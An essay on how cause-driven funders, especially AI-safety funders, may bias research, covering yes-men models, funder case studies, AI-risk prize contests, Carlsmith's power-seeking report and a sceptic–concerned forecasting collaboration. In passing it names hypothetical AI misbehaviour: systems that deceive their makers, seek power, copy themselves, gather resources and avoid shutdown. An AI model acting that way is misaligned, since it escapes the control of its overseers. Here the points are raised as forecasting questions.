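A donor trying to prevent a rare catastrophe may never find out that its estimate of the risk was wrong, whereas one that buys a useless drug can find out within a few years. Whether the true risk over 50 years is 1% or 10%, the catastrophe will probably not happen in that time. A donor that began by thinking the two figures equally likely would, after 50 years without a catastrophe, still give the 10% figure a 48% chance of being right. It might also credit its own grants with preventing one.

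Smaller incidents can provide evidence sooner, but people may disagree about what that evidence implies for a much larger disaster, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Why staff agree with the boss

Wealthy donors usually learn about research from staff and grantees, some of whom would lose their jobs if the donor lost interest in the cause. Even people with secure jobs have a reason to agree with the donor. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of “Yes Men”*, explains why with a model of a firm that relies on a supervisor's judgement of a worker. The supervisor can't check the worker's report against the facts, so she compares it with her own opinion. This is reasonable, because careful work and her opinion should both usually be close to the truth. But a worker who wants a good evaluation will shift his report towards what he thinks she believes.

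Suppose a foundation's director thinks a risk is 10%, and an analyst's evidence points to 4%. The analyst reports 7%. The director takes this as independent support for a high estimate, although it partly reflects her own opinion.

The director may sincerely want the truth, but rewarding agreement is also how she gets people to work hard. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *“Yes Men,” Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. That may be so, but such a contract would be hard to write for research. In a later survey, Prendergast (1999) points out that employers often use subjective evaluation because they can't specify every part of a job in advance, which is certainly true of research. Cause funders also tend to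 publish their beliefs, so grantees can easily learn which findings would agree with them.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that companies that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He thinks the real problem is in government, where the habit carries no market penalty. If he is right, foundations are vulnerable too, because an endowed foundation can keep making grants on a false estimate for decades, and the people it fails to help may never know.

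Staff can also mislead a donor whose aims they share. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who wants what the decision-maker wants, except that he sees no value in her rejecting every project. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to her, he recommends projects that look good to her, even if both would be better off with a different one. A charity's programme officer might do this if he feared that an honest recommendation would lead the donor to spend the money elsewhere.

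Colleagues don't necessarily correct each other either. In Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), wishful thinking spreads through a group when it harms the other members. If several people ignore signs that a programme is failing, the programme's prospects get worse, and the rest find the truth more painful to face.

These models are theoretical, and none is about foundations. They show that a donor who wants accurate information won't necessarily get it. Still, some mission-driven funders have paid for research whose results went against their hopes and let it be published.

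### The prayer trial

Templeton's $2.4 million funded a trial of intercessory prayer, or prayer for other people. Herbert Benson, a Harvard cardiologist, led the trial, which divided 1,802 heart bypass patients into three groups. Catholic monks and nuns and a Protestant ministry prayed for two of the groups. Silk reports both the share of patients the researchers expected to have complications and the share that did.

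| What patients knew | Prayers from the trial's volunteers | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might receive prayers | No | 50% | 51% |
| They might receive prayers | Yes | 40% | 52% |
| They would receive prayers | Yes | 30% | 59% |

The top two rows differ only in whether patients were prayed for, which had almost no effect. The bottom two differ in what patients knew, and those who knew they were being prayed for did significantly worse. The researchers later speculated that knowing this had made patients anxious.

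Benson's team published the result in 2006 but played down the apparent harm, saying it might be due to chance. An editorial in the same journal asked whether the team would have said the same of an equally large benefit.

The John Templeton Foundation put the study on its website. It later moved away from the question, and an article on its site now calls such trials ill advised on scientific and theological grounds. *Templeton announce new prayer study. But what about their old one?* (Law, 2017) reports that the foundation announced a study of how prayer affects the people who pray, and described testing its effects on others as a "dead end".

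The accuracy argument predicts that a philanthropist will drop a remedy that failed. But the article's objections to such trials, including the religious one that people shouldn't put God to the test, could have been raised just as easily before Templeton paid for this one. The article also mentions a 2007 Cochrane review that found the evidence promising enough to justify more trials.

### The Gates Foundation's teaching programme

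The Gates Foundation's programme began in 2009 in three US school districts and four groups of charter schools. They rated teachers on classroom observations and the growth in their students' test scores, and used the ratings in decisions about hiring, dismissal, training and pay. The programme cost $575 million, according to Valdosta State University's *Gates’ Teacher Effectiveness Initiative Fell Short, Study Finds*. The foundation contributed more than $200 million of that, according to the headline of Wan (2018), *The Gates Foundation Spent $200M+ Trying to Improve Teacher Performance*.

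RAND and the American Institutes for Research evaluated the programme for six years, comparing the schools with similar ones that hadn't taken part. The final report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), found that the schools had adopted and used the ratings. But the programme missed its goals for achievement and graduation, and with minor exceptions its students did not do dramatically better than students in the comparison schools. The evaluators couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong or the schools had carried it out incompletely.

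Greene (2018), in *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, argues that the report's summary was too gentle. He says a reader had to work through 587 pages and a long appendix to learn that results were generally "null to negative". His criticism of the tone is fair, although the summary did state that the programme had failed to meet its goals.

Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg (2016) published interim estimates, so the foundation didn't have to wait for the final report. In October 2017 Bill Gates said in a speech that the foundation would no longer invest directly in new projects based on rating teachers. It kept working on schools in other ways.

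### The Nutrition Science Initiative

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation funded a group with much stronger views than its own. John Arnold, a wealthy financier, contacted the journalist Gary Taubes after hearing him call for better research on diet, according to Scientific American's *Journalist Gary Taubes Raises Bucks to Disprove His Diet Theory*. Taubes believed that carbohydrates cause obesity by raising insulin, which makes the body store fat. He and the physician Peter Attia founded the Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI) to test such ideas. Arnold's foundation gave it $5 million in 2012 and committed another $40 million the next year (Prepared Foods, 2013).

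In NuSI's first study, 17 overweight or obese men lived in research wards for eight weeks. They ate a high-carbohydrate diet for four weeks, then a diet with the same calories but very little carbohydrate. If Taubes was right, they should have burned noticeably more energy on the second diet. On the study's main measure, their daily energy use rose from 2,617 to 2,650 kilocalories (Hall 2019, *Mystery or method?*). The increase of 33 kilocalories was not statistically significant, and the researchers had decided in advance that anything below 150 would be too small to matter. They didn't randomise the order of the diets, so the study couldn't separate the effect of the diet from the effect of time.

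NuSI had promised to leave the science to the researchers. Guyenet's *Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI) in retrospect* reports that after the result came in, NuSI criticised the design it had approved and asked for the data. It also had the researchers withdraw a conference abstract because they hadn't given it the two weeks' notice their contract required. In 2015 the researchers wrote to ask for their academic freedom back, and NuSI replied that it wanted a closer role in the next study. The researchers still published the result in 2016.

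Attia left at the end of 2015. Kevin Hall, who led the study, resigned from his NuSI-supported role early in 2016, and the Arnold money stopped that year. In *A more complete picture of the collapse of NuSI*, Guyenet corrected his first account after speaking to Attia. He now thinks NuSI lost its funding partly because it lost Attia, its best fundraiser, so the timing alone doesn't show that Arnold was punishing interference.

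NuSI's other studies had mixed results. In one, 609 adults lost similar amounts of weight on low-fat and low-carbohydrate diets. In another, people who had lost weight burned more energy on a low-carbohydrate diet, as Taubes would expect. When NuSI closed in 2021, Taubes (2021) posted a summary that still presented NuSI's first study as awkward for his opponents. The summary relied on a secondary measure that had shown an increase of 150 kilocalories, but Hall had since recalculated the increase and found that it was not significant.

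Arnold's foundation had said it wanted reliable evidence about diet, and any clear answer would have served that aim. But NuSI's founders had staked their reputations on one answer, and they, rather than the foundation, dealt with the researchers.

### When the need for accuracy works

In each of these cases, the results undermined a remedy or a theory but not the funder's broader cause. Gates could still try to improve schools, and Templeton could still study prayer. A foundation would face a harder test in deciding whether to publish a study showing that the problem it exists to solve is minor. Three published cases also cannot show how often funders withhold unfavorable results.

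A funder's need for accuracy is most likely to limit bias when mistakes soon show up in measurable outcomes, such as test scores or surgical complications, and when the findings could change what the funder supports. The people reporting the findings also need enough job security to risk displeasing the funder. Hall, for example, could leave NuSI without losing his career because he worked for the US National Institutes of Health.

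A funder of AI safety has good reason to want to know whether a safeguard stops a model from helping someone make a weapon, because testers can often find out quickly and the funder can switch to a better safeguard if the first one fails. The funder has much less reason to pay to learn whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 10%, since both figures may justify the same grants and the higher one is more useful in a campaign.

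## Does paying sceptics and bringing opponents together reduce the bias?

If a funder's staff and grantees tend to tell it what it already believes, it could pay other people to disagree. Several funders of AI risk research have tried this by offering prizes for changing their minds, publishing critical reviews of their own work, and paying for projects in which people who were worried about AI risk and people who weren't worked on the same questions. Economists had already explained why a decision-maker might learn more from opponents than from one neutral expert.

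### Why opponents can be better informants

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) imagine a judge who must choose between two causes or leave things as they are. She needs researchers to look for evidence, but she can't see how hard they look and can reward them only based on her final decision.

Suppose a regulator hires one researcher to find out whether the rules on a pesticide should be tighter or looser. If he finds strong evidence on both sides, she leaves the rules alone. She would also leave them alone if he did no research, so she can't reward a thorough search without also rewarding idleness. If she pays him only when she changes the rules, he will stop after his first discovery, because evidence for the other side would cancel it out and he would lose his fee.

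She does better with two researchers, one paid if she tightens the rules and the other if she loosens them. Both then have a reason to search hard and to hide unwelcome evidence, but each has an opponent looking for what the other hides. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the model to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision, and concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial researchers.

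*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) describes an adviser who would want the same decision as the decision-maker if they agreed on the facts, but who starts with a different opinion about them. Suppose a funder thinks a risk is 10%, an adviser thinks it is 6%, and both would move halfway towards the result of a new study. The adviser expects the study to find about 6%, which would bring the funder down to 8%, so he has a reason to carry it out. An adviser who already agreed with the funder would expect the study to leave the funder's estimate at 10% on average, so he would have less to gain from it.

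The disadvantage is that the sceptic may hide the result. If the study points to 12%, he will raise his own estimate to 9%, but the funder would raise hers from 10% to 11%. He would rather she stayed at 10%, so he keeps quiet. She may suspect this when she hears nothing and raise her estimate anyway, which gives him a second reason to look for evidence he can show her. Che and Kartik call this second reason a motive to "avoid prejudice". They conclude that a decision-maker with a wide choice of advisers should pick one who disagrees with her somewhat.

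Both models need a judge who will act on the evidence. She can start with an opinion, as the funder does in the second model, but she has to be willing to change it. If she will stay at 10% whatever a study finds, the adviser has no reason to do one, and a researcher paid only when his side wins won't look for evidence if his side can't win. This is a problem for a foundation with a cause, because it is usually both a party to the dispute and its judge.

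### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 FTX's Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about AI or informed a panel of outside judges. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, published the fund's probabilities and said how far an entrant would have to move them to win $500,000.

| Question | Fund's probability | Needed to win $500,000 |
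|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, will losing control of it cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential? | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% |

An entrant who moved either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund also offered $200,000 for the best critique of its position, even if that position didn't change.

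The fund stood to gain from good answers, which could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, but it also judged the entries. Beckstead recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. The fund therefore arranged for the forecasting company Good Judgment to choose a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions). If this panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

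The panel was closer to an uncommitted judge than what most funders provide, but it would read only a selection of popular or nominated entries, and its approval earned less prize money than the fund's. Nobody found out how well this would have worked, because FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

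Open Philanthropy described its 2023 contest as the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's and awarded six winners a total of $225,000. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that it attracted 135 entries. All six winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges.

One of the two $50,000 prizes went to an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow about financial markets. It argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save and interest rates would be higher than they were, so either the markets were badly wrong or such AI was not close. The other $50,000 prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that humans' sudden leap in ability came from peculiarities of evolution and gives no reason to expect a similar leap in AI. Another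 winner estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would learn by default to deceive their makers.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far below the experts' estimates. Open Philanthropy afterwards gave the institute a separate $75,000 for the tournament, and Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. The funder hadn't paid to run the tournament, but in December 2022 it had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

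A reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of opinions, and that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He didn't name any grant that had changed. Open Philanthropy has since increased its spending on AI safety several times over, but AI progressed quickly in those years, which could have outweighed anything in the entries.

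Some readers thought the judges had picked weak arguments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, complained that nobody could tell which points the judges had found persuasive. The judges had said they sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. That is a reasonable way to run an essay prize, but a sceptic's win then doesn't show that the funder took the scepticism seriously.

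The prizes were also small, totalling $300,000, or less than 0.2% of the $168 million that Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety and security the following year. A $50,000 prize can reward an essay, but it can't pay a sceptical researcher for a decade or fund her students' training. If the funder's choice of grantees has biased the field, a contest like this removes very little of that bias.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

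Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review a 2021 report by one of its own staff, Joe Carlsmith. *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the six numbers to get about 5%.

Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments and estimates. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of two reviewers near the extremes, David Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, and with the combined view of superforecasters who later considered the same steps.

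| Step | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
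| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

These figures show where the disagreement lies, which a single probability would not. Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agree about whether people will be able to build such systems, but they differ by a factor of 750 on whether making them safe will be much harder than making them attractive.

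The reviewers' estimates also depended heavily on the format. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six steps multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked directly. Some reviewers worried that dividing a prediction into many steps produces figures that are too low, because people hesitate to give any one step a probability near 100%.

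The Future Fund had started the superforecasters' review, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their records on long-term questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried. Each reason is defensible, but someone determined not to change his mind could give the same three, so outsiders can't tell from them how open Carlsmith was. His own estimate of the risk had risen to more than 10% by May 2022, after he made the report public.

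The reviews informed readers more than they influenced the funder's own position. Anyone who doubts Carlsmith's 5% estimate can see what a dozen other people thought and why, and the funder included some strong critics.

### Opponents who share a study

Critics and defenders can also work together on a study, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. They agree beforehand on the method and on what evidence should change each side's mind, often with a neutral colleague as referee. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) used this approach in *Income and emotional well-being* to resolve a dispute about money and happiness.

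In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, reported that happiness kept rising above that level. Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed to look for an explanation together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

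They suspected that happiness did level off, but only among an unhappy minority, so they reanalysed Killingsworth's data. Among roughly the least happy 20%, happiness rose with income and then flattened. It kept rising among happier people, and rose even faster among the happiest. The older survey used yes-or-no questions, which most people answered cheerfully, so it measured differences in unhappiness better than differences in happiness. Killingsworth had missed the pattern because he had looked only at averages.

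Both sides had been partly right, and they could discover this because a large dataset that could answer the question already existed. People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 have no comparable data.

### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks to discuss AI risk. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it.

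The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The institute chose them for the quality of their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. It found the concerned group by asking Open Philanthropy's staff for recommendations and then searching more widely among AI safety and generalist researchers. Participants debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

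They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, but the debate probably caused little of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited an argument about evidence, which concerned how often other species had died out after humans arose.

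The project's main aim was to find "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Participants and staff proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

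They give an example that helps explain why the best questions achieved so little. Suppose a sceptic puts the long-term risk at 1%. He sees a 20% chance of a worrying discovery, which would raise his estimate to 3.4%. Without the discovery, his estimate would fall to 0.4%. Whether the discovery happens is a very informative question for him, since one answer would more than triple his estimate. But even then he would remain far below someone who started at 25%.

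Most of the disagreement was about timing and how to reason. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, which the concerned group was more willing to rely on.

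### What has happened to the forecasts

These probabilities are now more than three years old. Most of the short-run questions won't resolve until 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The Hugging Face break-in alone doesn't establish that AI agents can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. This is a reason to give both groups' other forecasts of AI progress less weight, but someone who misjudged when AI would reach this level in mathematics could still be right about whether it will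 kill everyone.

The institute's researchers returned to the project in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the first report's subtitle used the phrase "potential and pitfalls". Superforecasters' views don't seem to have moved much in the meantime either. In another survey in August 2025, their median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 0.15%, though this was an intuitive impression rather than a worked-out forecast.

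### Which sceptics, and on whose terms?

A funder that pays for disagreement can still influence what kind it gets. The Future Fund preferred arguments with explicit probabilities and clearly stated premises, in the style of analytic philosophy. It also planned to rely partly on people it trusted to decide which entries deserved serious attention. A historian who thought that nobody could put a meaningful number on extinction would have struggled to win, even if she was right. These preferences were practical, because vague objections are hard to assess. But they gave entrants an incentive to write to the fund's tastes, and the people best at this probably already shared much of its outlook.

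In the institute's project, Open Philanthropy influenced the sceptics mainly through what they read and heard. Before the debate, they had to read a series by Holden Karnofsky, the funder's co-founder, and other material its staff recommended. Most of them also attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. This was a fair test of whether sceptics would become worried once they understood the arguments, but a weaker test of whether worried people would become sceptical, which matters more for detecting the funder's bias.

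The sceptics may also have been easier to resist than other critics would have been. Few were AI specialists, and one admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise" on a question about the price of computing power. But they spent more time on the project than the concerned group, a median of 80 hours compared with 31. One reader of the institute's summary thought it significant that people with good forecasting records had heard the case for alarm at length and barely changed their views. The reader added that they had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas safety researchers would have to accept that their work was less important than they had believed. However, most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next two years, while these forecasts covered the next 77.

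Neither group of 11 can represent a whole camp. The institute picked people who were likely to collaborate well, which would tend to exclude the most stubborn on each side. It also selected them by how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so it had no particular reason to include AI ethics researchers, or economists who think the money would do more good elsewhere.

This last omission matters because many of the sceptics didn't oppose the funder's work. Several considered even a 1% risk worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

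## Which safeguards suit a funder with a cause?

Rules against commercial bias mostly deal with payments, products and the right to publish. Authors must declare who paid them, committees exclude shareholders, and contracts stop companies from suppressing trial results. A foundation can follow all these rules and still bias a field, because it has no product and influences research mainly by choosing whom to fund. Safeguards for foundations have to cover four sources of bias: the choice of question, the selection of grantees, pressure on grantees, and selective reporting of their findings.

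Hardly anyone has tested such safeguards on foundations, so most of the case for them rests on reasoning and on experience in neighbouring fields.

### Declaring a position in advance

The easiest safeguard is for the funder to publish a dated statement of its beliefs before inviting applications. A foundation that opposes a pesticide, for example, could state that it thinks the chemical harms children, that it has campaigned for a ban since 2020, and that it would close the programme if large studies found no harm. Readers could then allow for the foundation's views, and a reviewer could code the foundation's preferred answer without guessing from its later campaigns.

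Catalog of Bias recommends that researchers declare their advocacy positions and, where appropriate, explain how their assumptions could affect their choice of outcomes or their interpretation. It cites no evidence that this reduces bias. A foundation's own disclosure could even increase bias, because applicants learn from it what the foundation hopes to hear. Researchers who doubt the cause may not apply, and grantees may slant their reports. This effect is probably small, since most applicants already know a campaigning foundation's views, but disclosure doesn't change who gets the money.

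### A duty to publish

A duty to publish is a stronger safeguard than the freedom to publish, because freedom still lets grantees leave out unwelcome results. The Health Effects Institute, a US body that funds research on air pollution, lets its researchers publish in journals as they like but also requires a full report of every analysis. It then publishes both positive and negative findings, according to *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022). A grantee who wanted to leave out an analysis to please a funder would have to break the reporting requirement.

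The best evidence for a duty to publish comes from drug trials, where Oostrom roughly estimated that unpublished trials account for most of the sponsorship effect. Preregistration makes the duty easier to enforce, because anyone can compare the plan with the report. The Nutrition Science Initiative used a two-week notice clause to have a conference abstract withdrawn, so a contract should let the funder read a paper early but not delay it.

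Reviewing and publishing every report is expensive, perhaps too expensive for a $50,000 grant. Some material also shouldn't be published. The Health Effects Institute withholds personal data about participants, and a funder of AI safety wouldn't want a grantee to publish instructions for getting a model to help with a pathogen. Someone other than the funder should decide what to withhold, because the funder could use these exceptions to hide results.

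### Letting other people choose the grantees

A foundation that wants to prevent selection bias has to let someone else choose the grantees. It could set the subject and the budget, then have an independent panel rank the applications. In the dam example, if the two groups of engineers submitted equally good proposals, a panel that judged only quality would split the 20 grants about evenly. The average estimate would then be about 11% instead of 15.5%.

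This works only if the funder doesn't pick the panel for its views. At Florida State University, the Koch foundation appointed the committee that screened job candidates. A foundation could instead ask a scientific academy to nominate the panel. In a small field, though, the funder may have paid most of the qualified people, and few of them will be neutral. Bero and Grundy's idea of choosing panel members with contrasting opinions is more practical there than looking for neutral ones.

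Some organisations with a cause have adopted weaker protections. In 1994 the Massachusetts Breast Cancer Coalition, an activist group, founded the Silent Spring Institute, which won $1 million a year from the state to study breast cancer and the environment on Cape Cod. *Community-Initiated Breast Cancer and Environment Studies and the Precautionary Principle* describes how the institute handled the activists' influence. Its board included three of the coalition's representatives and could hire and fire the lead scientist, but under the grant it needed the state's approval to replace key staff. The board also set up an advisory committee of outside scientists and supported publication in peer-reviewed journals. These measures gave the lead scientist some protection against dismissal for an unwelcome finding, but did little to prevent the board from hiring a scientist who shared the activists'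 views.

Panels are slow, and they may favour safe projects over unusual ones. A panel of ordinary computer scientists in 2005 would probably have rejected most proposals on AI catastrophe, whether or not the danger was real. A foundation with unusually good judgement would also lose the benefit of that judgement if a panel chose its grants.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute combines independent panels with money from vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which often want opposite answers. In 1977 the US Clean Air Act began to require vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on bad terms, and Greenbaum later called the result "dueling, defensive science" while he was the institute's president. The two sides launched the institute in 1980 to produce research that both could trust.

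The EPA and the vehicle industry provide balanced shares of the Health Effects Institute's core budget. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) gives the agency's contribution as $25 million for 2015–2020. Both sponsors approve the institute's board, but its members can't be affiliated with either. The board appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors.

According to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), sponsors and others suggest priorities, but a research committee sets them and invites applications. Outside experts score the applications, and the committee recommends studies to the board. Independent auditors check some studies partway through, including those likely to affect regulation. A committee separate from the research committee then reviews the final report and writes a critique, which the institute publishes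 with the report.

Neither sponsor can choose sympathetic researchers under this system. Researchers also face less pressure, because their next grant doesn't depend on a sponsor's approval and a finding that disappoints one sponsor may please the other.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, reviewed the institute early on. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that EPA and industry officials considered the institute's work credible and objective, though the institute had completed only four of its 49 projects. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy. If the true figure was close to that, the agency was helping to pay for a good deal of work it had no urgent use for, which is a drawback of letting someone else choose the projects.

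The Health Effects Institute faced a harder test after the government set new air pollution standards in 1997. The standards relied on two studies linking fine particles in the air to higher death rates, one in six US cities and the other using American Cancer Society data. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned the studies, so the institute arranged an independent reanalysis with full access to the data. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) confirmed the original findings.

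Vehicle makers were paying about half the institute's core costs and had little reason to welcome this result. The EPA had reason to welcome it, so the case isn't evidence that the institute would publish something both sponsors disliked. But if either sponsor had paid for the reanalysis alone, the other could have dismissed it much more easily.

The institute's findings didn't settle the scientific dispute for everyone. James Enstrom analysed American Cancer Society data for 1982 to 1988, found no relationship between fine particles and total deaths, and argued that the institute's findings weren't robust. Several researchers who had worked on the earlier studies strongly criticised his paper. Enstrom disputed a result rather than the way the institute chooses or reviews research.

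The Health Effects Institute's structure has weaknesses too. Its conflict of interest policy covers conflicts "financial or otherwise", but the institute specifically asks investigators to report financial relationships, so an investigator might not disclose years of campaigning against diesel cars.

A cautious conclusion can also help one side. *Potential Human Health Effects Associated with Unconventional Oil and Gas Development* (2019), published by HEI-Energy, an affiliate of the Health Effects Institute, reviewed studies of fracking and health. The Marcellus Shale Coalition, a gas industry group, publicised its conclusion that weaknesses in 25 studies prevented the reviewers from determining whether there was harm. The group used this against "anti-energy activists" who had cited the studies. Doubt about harm may be enough to help a company that wants to keep drilling, even though an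 inconclusive review is not evidence of safety.

Philanthropists who want to copy this model may struggle to find an opponent to share the cost. The institute's own Global Initiatives programme, which focuses on air pollution in poorer countries, gets its money from philanthropies, development agencies and others. The Health Effects Institute (2025) lists Coefficient Giving, the Clean Air Fund, UNICEF and the World Bank as supporters. All of them presumably want cleaner air, and the list includes no polluting company. In April 2025 the programme also had no review committee of its own, because it had only recently begun to fund independent research. The institute planned to review that work in the same way.

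Even a fund with two opposed contributors could neglect important questions. A pesticide maker and a foundation that opposes it might both pay to study the pesticide, while neither paid to find out whether poverty explained the children's symptoms. Either could also threaten to leave. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors renew their support every five years, so a sponsor that can't punish one researcher could still withdraw its money from the whole institute. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* suggests independent funds that industry must pay into. Governments are unlikely to require this of foundations, but a foundation could provide ten years' funding up front.

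A fund for AI risk research shared by Coefficient and Anthropic would do little to balance opposing interests, because Coefficient's main donors invested in Anthropic and both organisations take the risk of catastrophe seriously. A company that opposes strict rules on AI would be a better partner, if it agreed to take part.

### Long grants and limits on dependence

An unrestricted grant supports an organisation instead of a particular project, so the grantee can change its research question without asking the funder. If the grant also lasts ten years instead of two, the grantee faces one renewal decision in a decade instead of five. This should reduce the pressure to please the funder, although there seems to be no good measurement of how much.

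Long grants don't stop a foundation from choosing people it already agrees with, and may make this more likely because the foundation can't easily withdraw its money later. Those people then have a decade to publish and train students. Conservative foundations' steady support for think tanks with a consistent message on climate shows how long that influence can last. A long grant also commits the foundation to keep paying even if the work is poor.

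Grantees can reduce their dependence on a funder by limiting its share of their income. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, but it doesn't specify a percentage. A grantee with $3 million from other donors could accept up to $3 million from Coefficient under a 50% limit, $2 million under a 40% limit, or $1 million under a 25% limit.

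When the limit is close to half, each dollar from another donor allows the grantee to take about one more from Coefficient. Coefficient calls this an implicit match, and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. It presents the limit mainly as a way for policy groups to gain influence, but the limit should also reduce pressure on grantees. A group could probably survive losing 30% of its income after publishing an unwelcome result, but not 90%.

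Such limits are hard to apply across a field that one funder dominates. The other specialist AI safety funders gave roughly $154 million in 2025. If grantees had relied only on these funders and Coefficient, and each had capped Coefficient's share of its income at half, they could have accepted at most about $154 million of the $351 million Coefficient committed. Some would have had to turn down money and do less research.

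A limit on reliance on any one funder should also count donors rather than grant-makers. A group with four funders may still depend mostly on one couple's fortune if that couple also finances the other funders.

### More than one large funder

In a 2026 proposal, an adviser to wealthy donors argues that two funders of Coefficient's size would be better than one twice as big. If Coefficient drops a grantee, often no other funder can take over as its main supporter. He recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. That sounds like silent pressure, though it concerns strategy rather than research findings. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, because he runs an advisory business and a small fund.

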